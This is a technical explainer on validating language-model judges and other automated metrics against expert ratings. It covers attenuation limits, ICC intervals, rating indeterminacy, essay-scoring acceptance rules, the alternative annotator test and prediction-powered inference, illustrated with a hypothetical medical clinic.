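The essays, teachers and model stayed the same, and the high agreement between runs rules out noise as the main cause of the differences. The method that combined five judgments was the most repeatable and had almost no offset, but it was the worst at telling good essays from weak ones. Its ICC(2,1) is slightly higher than that of the method with reference material, but only because that method's scores were too high on average. Taking the median of three runs barely helped any method, with the largest gain being from 0.525 to 0.541.

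The best method added both examples and reasoning, so the study can't show which helped. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites experiments on other tasks in which representative examples tended to raise agreement with people and more complex rubrics lowered it. In its own experiment, clarifying the rubric made judges agree more with one another but not with people. A clinic that refines a prompt until two judges agree may therefore not improve accuracy.

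The scores can change even if the clinic keeps the same prompt. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average essay score fell by 133 points out of 1,000. An ICC therefore describes one version of a metric, with one prompt and one scale, applied to one kind of item. If the clinic changes any of these, it needs new expert ratings, or at least a new comparison with the old ratings, before relying on the same ICC.

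## How expert disagreement limits measured agreement

When experts disagree with one another, a metric cannot match all of their ratings. Even a perfect metric would therefore have a correlation below 1 with those ratings, and how far below depends on how reliable the ratings are.

### The highest correlation a perfect metric can reach

Suppose a physician's mark is the reply's true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average mark that many similar physicians would give. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to the metric, they leave the covariance between the marks and the metric unchanged. But they increase the spread of the marks, which lowers the correlation:

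observed correlation = correlation with true scores × √reliability

Disagreement among experts lowers the correlation between a metric and their ratings, an effect statisticians call attenuation. Since a metric's correlation with the true scores can't exceed 1, its observed correlation with the ratings can't exceed the square root of their reliability. If one physician's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, a perfect metric would have a correlation of √0.40, or 0.63, with them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of three such physicians' ratings has a reliability of 0.67, which raises the limit to 0.82.

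| Physicians averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation of a perfect metric | Correlation of one more physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The last column uses a formula from *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026). Another physician's marks contain errors, as does the average, so the correlation between them is √(reliability of one physician × reliability of the average). Suppose three physicians' marks correlate at only 0.40 with each other, and a metric correlates at 0.50 with their average. The metric seems to do better than the physicians, but a fourth physician's marks would correlate at 0.52 with the same average.

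Uto found this pattern in essays by English learners, each marked by two raters from a pool of 26. The weighted kappa between raters averaged 0.50. The formula predicts that another rater would reach 0.58 against the mean of the two, and a perfect program 0.82. A standard scoring program reached 0.54, higher than the raters' agreement with each other but lower than the prediction for another rater. The formula also predicts real raters' agreement with an average well. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of recordings. The predicted correlation between one rater and the average was 0.60, and the measured correlation was 0.62. A perfect program could have reached 0.99, because averaging 80 ratings removes nearly all the noise.

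Noise in the metric lowers the limit further. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) calculates the limit as the square root of the product of the metric's reliability and the experts' reliability. If a language-model judge has a run-to-run reliability of 0.80, the limit on its agreement with the mean rating of three physicians falls from 0.82 to 0.73.

A low limit doesn't fully explain every low correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.26 between a model's scores and people's ratings of how safe places looked in images. Rater disagreement limited the measurable correlation to 0.74, so the model's correlation with the true scores was still about 0.36.

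*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) extends the calculation to items whose ratings differ in noise or number. It estimates each item's error variance by dividing the variance of its ratings by their number, then subtracts the average of these estimates from the variance of the items' mean ratings. Dividing the result by the variance of the mean ratings gives their reliability. In one test, a program's predictions of speech quality correlated at 0.87 with listeners' ratings overall, but at only 0.39 for recordings with bursts of distortion. The limits on these correlations were 0.95 and 0.70. Dividing each correlation by its limit gives 0.92 and 0.56, so unreliable ratings explain only part of the drop.

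These limits depend on errors being independent. If the clinic's pharmacist writes the model answers and also rates the replies, the pharmacist's mistakes affect both the metric's scores and the human ratings, and the metric's correlation can exceed the limit. If all the raters share a mistake, their agreement overstates their reliability. Uto notes that the real limit for a perfect program would then be lower than the calculated one.

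### Experts and models on prostate cancer advice

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Supervised Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Lifestyle Management*, trained a model to advise prostate cancer patients on matters such as diet and exercise. Two urologists and a research specialist, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 50 answers from 1 to 5 for evidence, clarity, relevance, empathy and feasibility. Two language-model judges, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-R1, used the same criteria.

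| Comparison | ICC(3,k) | Implied single-rater ICC | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 1 and 2 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Experts 1 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Experts and models | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Qwen and DeepSeek | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

ICC(3,k) measures the reliability of the average of two sets of scores, so it is higher than the single-rater value. The second column shows the single-rater value, calculated from ICC(3,k) with the Spearman–Brown formula.

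The experts appear to have agreed with the models slightly better than with one another when agreement is measured by ICC, but less well when it is measured by Pearson correlation. The experts' ICCs are also hard to reconcile with their correlations. A single-rater consistency coefficient falls below r only if the two raters' scores have different spreads. To produce the gaps in the table, the larger standard deviation would have to be 3.3 times the smaller for experts 1 and 2, 3.7 times for experts 1 and 3, and 3.0 times for experts 2 and 3, but no three standard deviations have these ratios. The experts' ICCs may instead be single-rater coefficients that also count differences in severity. If so, the experts would have agreed with one another better than with the models on both measures.

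The two models agreed with each other best by either measure, but this doesn't mean they are more accurate than the experts. Suppose that true quality accounts for 30% of the variance in each model's scores, a preference that both models share for 40%, and independent noise for the rest. Their scores would then correlate at 0.70. If someone mistook this for their reliability, the attenuation formula would give a maximum correlation of 0.84 with true quality, but the actual correlation would be √0.30, or 0.55.

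Pooling the five criteria may also have raised the rating models' agreement, as pooling different kinds of tasks can. In the study's larger test of 2,500 questions, both models rated the trained model's answers much higher for empathy than for relevance.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found an even larger gap between agreement among models and agreement among people in ratings of legal reasoning about European human rights cases. For comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among three model judges and 0.09 among three human annotators. The model judges' scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33, which the paper interprets as evidence that the judges follow a pattern shared among models instead of human judgment.

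The attenuation formula makes this interpretation doubtful. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one annotator, a perfect judge would have a correlation of about 0.48 with the average rating of three annotators, and a fourth annotator would have a correlation of only about 0.14. The judges therefore matched the average rating at least as well as another annotator might have. These annotators disagreed too much for their ratings to show whether the judges were good or bad.

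### Why some experts agree so closely

In Mavrych, Yousef and colleagues (2026), *Visual recognition limitations in multimodal large language models*, experts agreed almost perfectly. Three professors rated four models' answers to questions about microscope images of tissue, on a scale from 1 (incorrect) to 4 (absolutely correct). Their ICCs were 0.989 for Claude's answers, 0.985 for Copilot's, 0.979 for Gemini's and 0.945 for GPT-4o's. The paper doesn't specify the form of the ICC, but even if these values are for the average of three experts, the single-expert values would still be 0.85 to 0.97.

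The agreement is partly due to the questions, which were about what tissue an image showed, what a marked structure looked like and what it did. The answers can be checked in a textbook, and the professors had a detailed rubric for each question. Mavrych and colleagues also included only images whose correct interpretation all their experts agreed on. By contrast, the prostate cancer experts judged qualities such as empathy and feasibility. Art experts similarly agreed less about the interpretive levels of a critique than about the descriptive ones.

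Measured agreement also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. The professors rated 42% of Claude's answers "poor" and 47% "excellent", close to the widest spread a four-point scale allows. They placed 11% of Claude's answers in the two middle categories, compared with 30% for GPT-4o, whose answers had the lowest ICC.

Assuming the reported ICCs are for averages, a rough calculation suggests that if the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of only half a point and the experts' errors stayed the same size, single-expert ICCs would be about 0.5 for GPT-4o's answers and almost 0.8 for the others. The spread in true scores therefore accounts for much of the professors' high agreement, but probably not all of it.

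When experts agree closely, noise in their ratings can't explain why a metric disagrees substantially with them. The metric is almost certainly wrong, unless the experts all share a mistake. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), for example, nine people rated 300 responses, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.97.

### Separating the items on which people agree

A single coefficient for a whole dataset can hide where a judge makes its mistakes, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend grouping the items by how much people agreed on them. In one of their datasets, five people labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet was the judge. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, except in the last column.

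| Items | Share of items | Among people | Judge and human majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall, the judge seems to agree with the majority as well as people agree with each other, but only because its agreement is higher than theirs on disputed items. Elangovan and colleagues show with simulated data that even random labels can have higher agreement on such items. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, a random label always matches one of them, so it agrees with each person half the time, while they never agree with each other.

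Elangovan and colleagues also point out that the judge scored 0.83 on unanimous items, against 1.00 for people. This comparison is unfair to the judge because people score 1.00 by definition on items where they all agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes disagree with the other five too. The judge's error rate is stronger evidence, because few items that five people labelled identically can have been hard to label. The judge gave a different answer on 11% of these items, and on 20% in a second dataset of the same kind.

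In another dataset, three experts rated the coherence of each summary from 1 to 5. Mistral Large's alpha with the experts' median was 0.55 on the most disputed summaries but only 0.35 on the unanimous ones. Its Spearman correlation was instead higher on the unanimous summaries, at 0.62 compared with 0.57. This is probably because the model never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, while the experts agreed most often at the ends of the scale.

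For qualities that people perceive differently, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the whole distribution of ratings instead of a single correct label. Their measure, binned Jensen–Shannon divergence, puts items with the same median human rating in one bin. Within each bin r, it compares the distribution of human ratings, Hᵣ, with the distribution of machine ratings, Mᵣ, and then averages over the bins:

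binned divergence = sum of (share of items in bin r) × JS(Hᵣ, Mᵣ)

JS is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Mistral's coherence ratings differed most from the experts' on the summaries the experts rated unanimously, where JS was 0.69. On the most disputed summaries, it was 0.30.

The measure can miss disagreement about individual items. Suppose three physicians rate one reply 1, 3 and 3 and another 3, 3 and 5, while three runs of a judge give the same two sets of ratings but swap the replies. Both replies have a median human rating of 3, so they share a bin. The pooled human and judge ratings in that bin are identical, so the divergence is zero, although the judge ranks the replies in the opposite order. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend reporting the measure alongside agreement at each level of human certainty. They also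 recommend plotting the human and machine ratings for each bin, which is how they found Mistral's missing 1s and 5s.

### Replies with more than one defensible rating

A physician can also find two ratings of the same reply defensible. "Rest and see how you feel tomorrow" may be safe advice for a young adult with a headache but unsafe for a patient who takes blood thinners. If the rating form doesn't describe the patient, "safe" and "unsafe" are both reasonable answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can arise from missing context, as here, or from a vague criterion such as "toxic".

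Most rating forms require a single answer, which loses information. Suppose a clinic asks physicians to rate two replies as "safe" or "unsafe". For reply A, 60% of physicians think only "safe" fits, while 40% accept either rating and choose each half the time, so the forms show 80% "safe" and 20% "unsafe". For reply B, 80% accept only "safe" and 20% accept only "unsafe", which produces the same totals. Yet 40% of physicians find "unsafe" defensible for A, compared with 20% for B. If the clinic withholds any reply that at least 30% of physicians could reasonably call unsafe, it should withhold A and send B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-answer data cannot recover this difference, however much is collected, unless the instructions specify which answer to give when several seem right.

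Requiring a single rating for each reply can also lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. A judge might consider the same ratings defensible as the physicians do, but always pick "unsafe" when both "safe" and "unsafe" are defensible. Its ratings would often differ from theirs, and it could score lower than a judge that is worse at identifying defensible ratings but resolves doubtful cases as the physicians do.

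Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. They selected one judge for having the highest agreement on forced answers, where raters must pick a single rating, and another using their own method, which counts every rating that a rater finds defensible. The judge selected on forced answers was up to 31% worse at its eventual task, either filtering content or estimating how common a property was. In an earlier version of the study with eight judges, Mistral Small ranked seventh for toxicity on forced answers, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, but it ranked first when all defensible ratings counted.

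The human raters had to choose a single answer, so these results depend on an assumption about how often they would also have accepted the other one. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of values for this, and asked the models directly which ratings were defensible. The experiments therefore show how much damage forced answers could do, but not how much they usually do. The models differed greatly in how they handled doubtful cases. When they rated the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model answering "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53.

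The simplest remedy is to write instructions that settle doubtful cases, for example by adding the option "depends on the patient". Otherwise, raters can mark every defensible answer, and the developer can compare the share of raters who accept each answer with the share of runs in which the judge accepts it. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items rated both this way and with a single forced answer were enough to correct a larger set of forced answers, though they used simulated human ratings.

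### Noise or legitimate difference

The attenuation formula treats all disagreement between experts as error. The best argument for this is that much disagreement comes from mistakes rather than differences of opinion. A tired physician who misses the word "daily" in a reply about methotrexate would change the rating after a second look. Reproducing such mistakes would make a metric worse. They average out across physicians, provided that different physicians make different mistakes.

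The best argument for preserving disagreement is that an average can describe a view nobody holds. If half the clinic's physicians rate a blunt reply 8 because it is honest and the other half rate it 2 because it is unkind, the mean is 5. A metric that scores the reply 5 matches the mean exactly, but no physician thinks the reply is mediocre. Guerdan and colleagues cite a growing "perspectivist" literature that treats such disagreement as information. The researchers would let the people who use the ratings decide how to resolve doubtful cases, since a content filter and a benchmark may need different answers.

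The clinic can measure how much of its physicians' disagreement is stable and how much is random by asking them to mark some replies again a few weeks later. Suppose two physicians' marks have a correlation of 0.40, while one physician's first and second marks have a correlation of 0.80. Then 40% of the variance in a physician's marks is shared with colleagues, another 40% is a stable personal view, and the remaining 20% is random. A metric that perfectly predicts the physicians' average opinion would have a correlation of 0.63 with one physician's marks, but a metric tailored to that physician could reach 0.89.

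An expert can hold a view consistently and still be wrong. If one physician consistently approves a dangerous dose, the clinic should correct the physician. If only one of three physicians notices the danger, averaging their ratings would hide the best one. When experts disagree about a fact, looking up the answer is better than averaging their ratings or preserving them all. The case for preserving differences is much stronger for qualities such as tone or feasibility, where no reference book can settle the disagreement.

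### Whether agreeing like another expert is enough

Developers often argue that a metric is good enough once it agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and human annotators, compared with 0.76 among the annotators. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses the same argument to justify scoring a whole benchmark with judges. For one of its three scores, the judge's kappa was 0.77, and kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

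The second comparison favours the judge because its score of 0.77 measures agreement with a combined label from five experts. If pairs of experts agreed at 0.75 on average, Uto's formula suggests that a sixth expert would reach roughly 0.84 against that label. *EUDAIMONIA* avoids this problem by comparing its judge with individual annotators.

Even a fair comparison can mislead if experts err at random and the metric errs systematically. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 replies, half of them acceptable. Each physician misjudges a random 10% of the acceptable replies and a random 10% of the unacceptable ones. The metric has the same error rates but always misjudges the same replies. It rejects 50 acceptable replies with unusual wording and approves all 50 replies that tell patients to take weekly methotrexate every day.

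| | One physician | Majority of three physicians | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a further physician | 82% | 88% | 82% |
| Kappa with a further physician | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Daily-methotrexate replies approved, out of 50 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 50 |

The metric scores exactly the same as another physician on both measures of agreement, and it could also pass a formal test for replacing one. But a second physician would probably catch what the first one missed, while running the metric again would give the same result. The clinic would also miss any difference in how often two chatbots made this mistake if it used the metric to choose between them.

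Real judges show a milder version of this problem. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), which tests models on riddles from many cultures, individual judges had kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 with two human annotators on whether an answer was correct, close to the annotators' agreement with each other. Yet the judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected solution, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so a second judge would often have repeated the first one's mistake. These judges would underrate a model that solves riddles in original ways, however many riddles it answered.

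## How to validate an automated evaluation pipeline

A developer can discover this kind of systematic error only by comparing a metric's scores with expert ratings of the same outputs. Suppose the clinic wants a language-model judge to compare four chatbots and to flag dangerous replies for a physician. Before collecting any ratings, the clinic should write down how much error it can accept in each task, because afterwards it will be tempted to report whichever statistic looks best. Say it can accept an error of up to half a point in the difference between two chatbots' average scores, and a judge that misses up to 5% of dangerous replies.

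### Choosing and rating the replies

A random sample shows how the judge performs in ordinary use, so the clinic should calculate its main statistics from one. But if 2% of replies are dangerous, 280 random replies will contain only five or six dangerous ones. The clinic needs more, so it can collect them from complaints or ask its pharmacist to write some. If the judge catches 60 out of 60, the clinic can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of replies like these. If it catches 20 out of 20, the clinic can only be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14%.

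Scores for random replies may also cluster around 7 or 8 out of 10. Adding weak and excellent replies lets the clinic test the judge across the whole scale, but the clinic must leave these extra replies out of the main ICC, because a wider spread of scores would raise it. The clinic also shouldn't search for dangerous replies among those the judge scored low, because the most important ones to find are those the judge approves.

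At least three physicians then rate the replies with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's scores, the chatbots' names or one another's marks. Calderon and colleagues explain that with only two raters, a comparison shows which of them the model resembles more, but there is no consensus to compare the model with. The clinic calculates the physicians' ICC before looking at the judge's scores, and if the physicians barely agree, it should revise the rubric first.

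### Comparing the scores

The clinic next plots the judge's scores against the physicians' averages to check for curved relationships, outliers and unused parts of the scale. It then reports the correlation, ICC(A,1), ICC(C,1), the limits of agreement (the range that contains about 95% of the differences) and the two error rates for flagging. Koo and Li ask researchers to report the software, the exact form of the ICC and a 95% confidence interval.

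The intervals are often wide. With two sets of scores, a consistency coefficient c corresponds to the ratio of mean squares

B/E = (1 + c) / (1 − c)

For a coefficient of c = 0.5, the ratio (1 + c)/(1 − c) is 3. With 50 replies, dividing and multiplying this ratio by 1.76, a value from the F distribution, gives an interval from 1.70 to 5.29. Converting the ends back to coefficients gives an interval from 0.26 to 0.68.

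| Replies | 95% interval if ICC(C,1) is 0.5 | 95% interval if ICC(C,1) is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.76 to 0.83 |

Fifty replies therefore can't distinguish a poor judge from a moderately good one.

These intervals assume independent replies, but if four chatbots answer the same 70 questions, a question that confuses the judge can produce four related errors. If errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 280 replies carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. The clinic can account for this with a bootstrap that repeatedly draws whole questions at random with replacement and recalculates the statistics each time. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) resampled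 individual grading criteria instead, and notes that this ignores the dependence between criteria from the same answer.

### Rescaling on one part and testing on another

If the judge's scores are too high or too compressed, the clinic can fit a correction on some of the questions and measure the remaining error on the others. For a linear regression with p fitted numbers and n replies, the expected squared error on new replies exceeds the error on the fitted ones by a factor of roughly

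(n + p) / (n − p)

A straight line has two fitted numbers, a slope and a constant. When it is fitted to 100 replies, its error is about 4% higher on new replies than on those 100. A regression that weights 19 metrics has 20 fitted numbers, and with the same 100 replies its error is about 50% higher on new ones.

Large models can overfit much more. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, trained a small language model on 60% of 12,976 student essays, used 20% for checks during development, and kept the last 20% for testing. Depending on the essay topic, the model's correlation with human scores was 0.83 to 0.93 on the training essays and 0.65 to 0.85 on the test essays. Only the test correlations estimate how well the model would score new essays on those topics.

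### Checking each group, each system and a few edits

An overall figure can hide a bad result for one group. Debelak and Ziegler also trained a version that sorted essays into high and low quality, which can be treated as pass and fail. On topic 8, it passed 12.2 percentage points more of the test essays than people did. Its accuracy on that topic was 73%, so the problem was easy to see.

On Topic 1, the published percentages imply that the model passed 26 of the 57 essays that people had failed, or 46%. Its F1 score of 0.95 was still the highest of the eight topics, and its accuracy was 91% because people passed 84% of the essays on this topic. The clinic should therefore check both error rates for each medical topic and patient group.

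The clinic should also calculate the judge's average error separately for each chatbot, since a bias towards one chatbot would distort the comparison. If the differences between the judge's and physicians' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the clinic could use 50 replies from each chatbot to estimate the difference in the judge's bias between any two chatbots to within about 0.6 points. The clinic set its tolerance at half a point, which requires about 70 replies from each chatbot, or 280 across all four.

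Another test is to edit replies and score them again. Debelak and Ziegler inserted ten random letters into each essay, and the scores before and after correlated at about 0.98. The correlation stayed high because most scores fell by similar amounts, but in the pass/fail version, 14% of the test essays that had passed now failed. Whether the drop is a fault depends on how much spelling should count. For the clinic, changing "once a week" to "once a day" should lower the score sharply, while changing the layout should not affect it.

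### Acceptance rules from essay scoring

Testing companies have scored essays by computer since the late 1990s, and their field has the best-known acceptance rules. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) wrote guidelines for using automated scores to complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. The guidelines cover whether the score reflects the intended skill, its agreement with human scores, its relation to independent measures, its performance on new tasks, and the consequences of using it. Numerical thresholds exist only for agreement with human scores:

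| What the rule compares | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa or correlation between automated and human scores | at least 0.70 |
| How far that agreement falls below agreement between two humans | at most 0.10 |
| Difference between the average scores, in standard deviations | at most 0.15 |

The first threshold is still in use for language models. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) describes values above 0.70 as generally acceptable and above 0.80 as strong.

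Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain that 0.70 means the automated scores account for about half of the variance, since 0.7² is 0.49. This reasoning works for a correlation but not for weighted kappa with squared penalties, which equals Lin's concordance coefficient and so also falls when the averages or spreads differ between the two sets of scores.

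The threshold also isn't adjusted for noise in the human scores. If one person's scores have a reliability of 0.50, a perfect program would correlate with them at only 0.71 and would barely pass. If the reliability is 0.90, a program can pass while accounting for only 54% of the variance in the true scores. The second rule helps by using human agreement as the benchmark, but on its own it would accept a program at 0.30 when two people agree at only 0.40. The third rule catches a general offset but misses biases that cancel out, such as scoring one group half a standard deviation too high and another group of equal size too low by the same amount.

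Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, show that a model can have an excellent weighted kappa and still misplace most essays at one level. They trained models to assign French learners' essays to the six European proficiency levels, from A1 to C2, using 27,683 exam essays. Their best model had a weighted kappa of 0.89 with the final labels, while two human raters had 0.83 with each other. The labels drew on both raters' scores, which makes them easier to match than one rater's. Yet the model placed about 56% of the C2 essays at C1 and only 40% at the correct level. On a six-level scale, weighted kappa counts an error of one level as 1/25 of the largest possible error, but a candidate who needs a C2 certificate fails if placed at C1.

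Weighted kappa can also be misleadingly high or low when most scores are alike, as *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) warns. Casabianca and colleagues explore an alternative called PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error. If M is the automated score and T is the true score (the average that many human raters would give), then

PRMSE = 1 − (average of (M − T)²) / (variance of T)

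On proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), a program that always gives the average score gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. PRMSE removes the noise in the human scores, but estimating that noise requires two human ratings for at least some items. PRMSE also has no accepted threshold.

Casabianca and colleagues warn against relying on the usual rules by citing a test item with a weighted kappa of 0.86, almost no difference in averages, and a PRMSE of only 0.25. These figures can't all describe the same set of scores, because with equal averages a kappa of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43, and at least 0.72 if the spreads are equal too. The researchers may have calculated kappa and PRMSE from different samples, or one from rounded scores and the other from unrounded ones. The French essays are better evidence that a scoring system can have a high kappa and still have a serious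 fault.

Debelak and Ziegler's 2026 checklist extends the older guidelines. Under it, a model should agree with human raters about as closely as they agree with each other, and be similarly accurate across groups. Scores before and after trivial edits should correlate above 0.90, and damaging edits should lower the scores. Developers should also score two halves of each text separately and correlate the results. For Debelak and Ziegler's model, this correlation was 0.80 on the test essays, after adjusting for the shorter texts.

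The checklist covers more kinds of failure than the agreement thresholds do, but most of its criteria have no numerical thresholds. The split-half test also suits essays better than medical advice, because a good judge could do badly on it if the only dangerous sentence is in the second half of a reply. Even a program that measures average word length could do well on the test.

### The alternative annotator test

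In Calderon and colleagues' test, the judge competes with each physician to match the rest of the panel. Let a be the share of replies on which the judge is at least as close to the others as the physician is, and b the share on which the physician is at least as close as the judge, so that ties count towards both. The judge beats the physician if a is significantly greater than

b − ε

where ε is the allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the panel, after a correction for making several comparisons. Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. They find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, though an allowance of 0.1 often takes 100 to 150.

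The choice of ε can determine whether the judge passes. Suppose that on 300 replies the judge is closer to the other physicians 20% of the time, each physician is closer 30% of the time, and the rest are ties. Then a is 70% and b is 80%, so the judge is worse than every physician. It still passes with an ε of 0.2, because a only has to be significantly above 60%, but it fails with an ε of 0.1, which raises the threshold to 70%. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with four models and ten datasets, almost every model failed when ε was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3.

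The recommended allowance, ε, is largest for experts because their time costs the most and their ratings are the most reliable. But mistakes on expert tasks are often the most serious too. Calderon and colleagues accept any value of ε that researchers can justify, including by how serious mistakes would be. A clinic could reasonably set ε close to zero for dangerous replies.

When experts give most items the same rating, a model can pass validation by mostly giving that rating too. In one of the datasets, 89% of the experts' ratings for the factual consistency of summaries were 5s. Mistral 7B passed the test for this quality because it also gave mostly 5s, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Across the four qualities in that dataset, Mistral's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rare ratings and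 recommend testing each quality separately.

The test is also easier to pass if the panel members are poor raters, so researchers should report how well the panel agrees. Changing the prompt can also alter the result, so a pass applies only to the prompt and panel tested. On the summaries, adding four scored examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt raised the average share of experts it beat from 0% to 77%.

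### How a weak metric can help without replacing experts

A metric that fails these tests can still reduce the number of expert ratings needed to estimate a chatbot's average quality. The method is called prediction-powered inference, a name that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, and it resembles a correction that survey statisticians have long used. Physicians rate a random sample of replies, the metric scores all of them, and the estimate is

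physicians' average on the sample + w × (metric's average on all replies − metric's average on the sample)

where w is a weight. Suppose the physicians' average on 100 replies is 6.8. The metric averages 7.9 on the same replies but 7.5 on all 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain better replies than usual. With a w of 0.8, the estimate is 6.8 + 0.8 × (7.5 − 7.9), or 6.48. If the metric scored every reply three points too high, both of its averages would rise by three and the estimate would stay the same.

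If the metric has scored so many replies that its overall average is almost exact, only the sample contributes noise. For a sample of n replies, the variance of the estimate is

(V₁ + w²V₂ − 2w × cov) / n

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the physicians' and the metric's scores, and cov is their covariance. The best weight is cov/V₂, which reduces the variance to

(1 − r²) × V₁/n

An automated metric can make an estimate of the mean physician rating more precise. Suppose physicians rate n replies, the metric scores those and many more, and r is the correlation between the scores and the ratings. The variance of the estimate is then about V₁(1 − r²)/n, compared with V₁/n without the metric, where V₁ is the variance of a single rating. So 100 physician ratings with the metric give about the same precision as 100/(1 − r²) without it. If the metric scores N replies in total, including the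 rated ones, r² in both formulas becomes r²(1 − n/N).

| Correlation with physicians | Value of 100 ratings, unlimited replies | Value of 100 ratings, 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 129 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 369 |

The gain is small for most lightweight metrics. BERTScore's correlation of 0.41 in the rare-disease study would make 100 ratings worth about 120. Disagreement among physicians also limits the gain. If one physician's ratings have a reliability of 0.40, even a perfect metric makes 100 of them worth only 167.

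The correction requires physicians to rate a random sample and the same version of the metric to score every reply. To compare chatbots, the clinic should apply the correction to each one separately. If the metric scores one chatbot's style too highly, the bias raises both of that chatbot's averages and cancels out. Calderon and colleagues cite Chatzi and colleagues (2024), who use this approach to rank language models. The correction doesn't make the score of any single reply more accurate, so it can't help the clinic flag dangerous replies.

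### Building a metric from 80 ratings

A developer with a small set of human ratings can also use them to build a better metric. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a program that starts from a task description and human ratings. By default, a language model writes 17 candidate judges, most of them with a single criterion or a rubric. The program adds 48 published metrics, selects the 30 candidates that seem most relevant, and scores the human-rated examples with each one.

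The program then combines the candidates with partial least squares, a regression method designed for many overlapping predictors and few examples. The method finds the weighted sum of the standardised metrics that has the greatest covariance with the human ratings, with the overall size of the weights fixed. The program keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, fits the regression again, and drops any generated judge with a negative weight.

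Ryan and colleagues compared the result with several alternatives, including an ordinary judge, the best single published metric and a model trained on the ratings. The table gives Kendall correlations with human ratings on test data, for two language models used as the judge.

| Task | Qwen3 32B: AutoMetrics | Qwen3 32B: best alternative | GPT-4o-mini: AutoMetrics | GPT-4o-mini: best alternative |
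|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Helpfulness of chat replies | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Product descriptions | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Code suggestions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

Ryan and colleagues say that AutoMetrics outperforms every alternative on all five tasks, but this is true only with Qwen. The gain is large for product descriptions and small for most of the other tasks. The human ratings include thumbs-up votes and whether programmers accepted a suggestion, so the results reflect users' preferences more than expert judgment.

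On the three datasets large enough to test, performance levelled off at about 80 rated examples. With fewer examples, the program may choose published metrics that match the ratings by coincidence. Among 30 independent metrics with no real relation to the ratings, there is a 79% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant correlation. Ryan and colleagues had only 37 travel plans for fitting, and leaving out the published metrics raised the correlation on their development data from 0.33 to 0.43. By default, the program now uses only generated judges when it has fewer than 80 examples.

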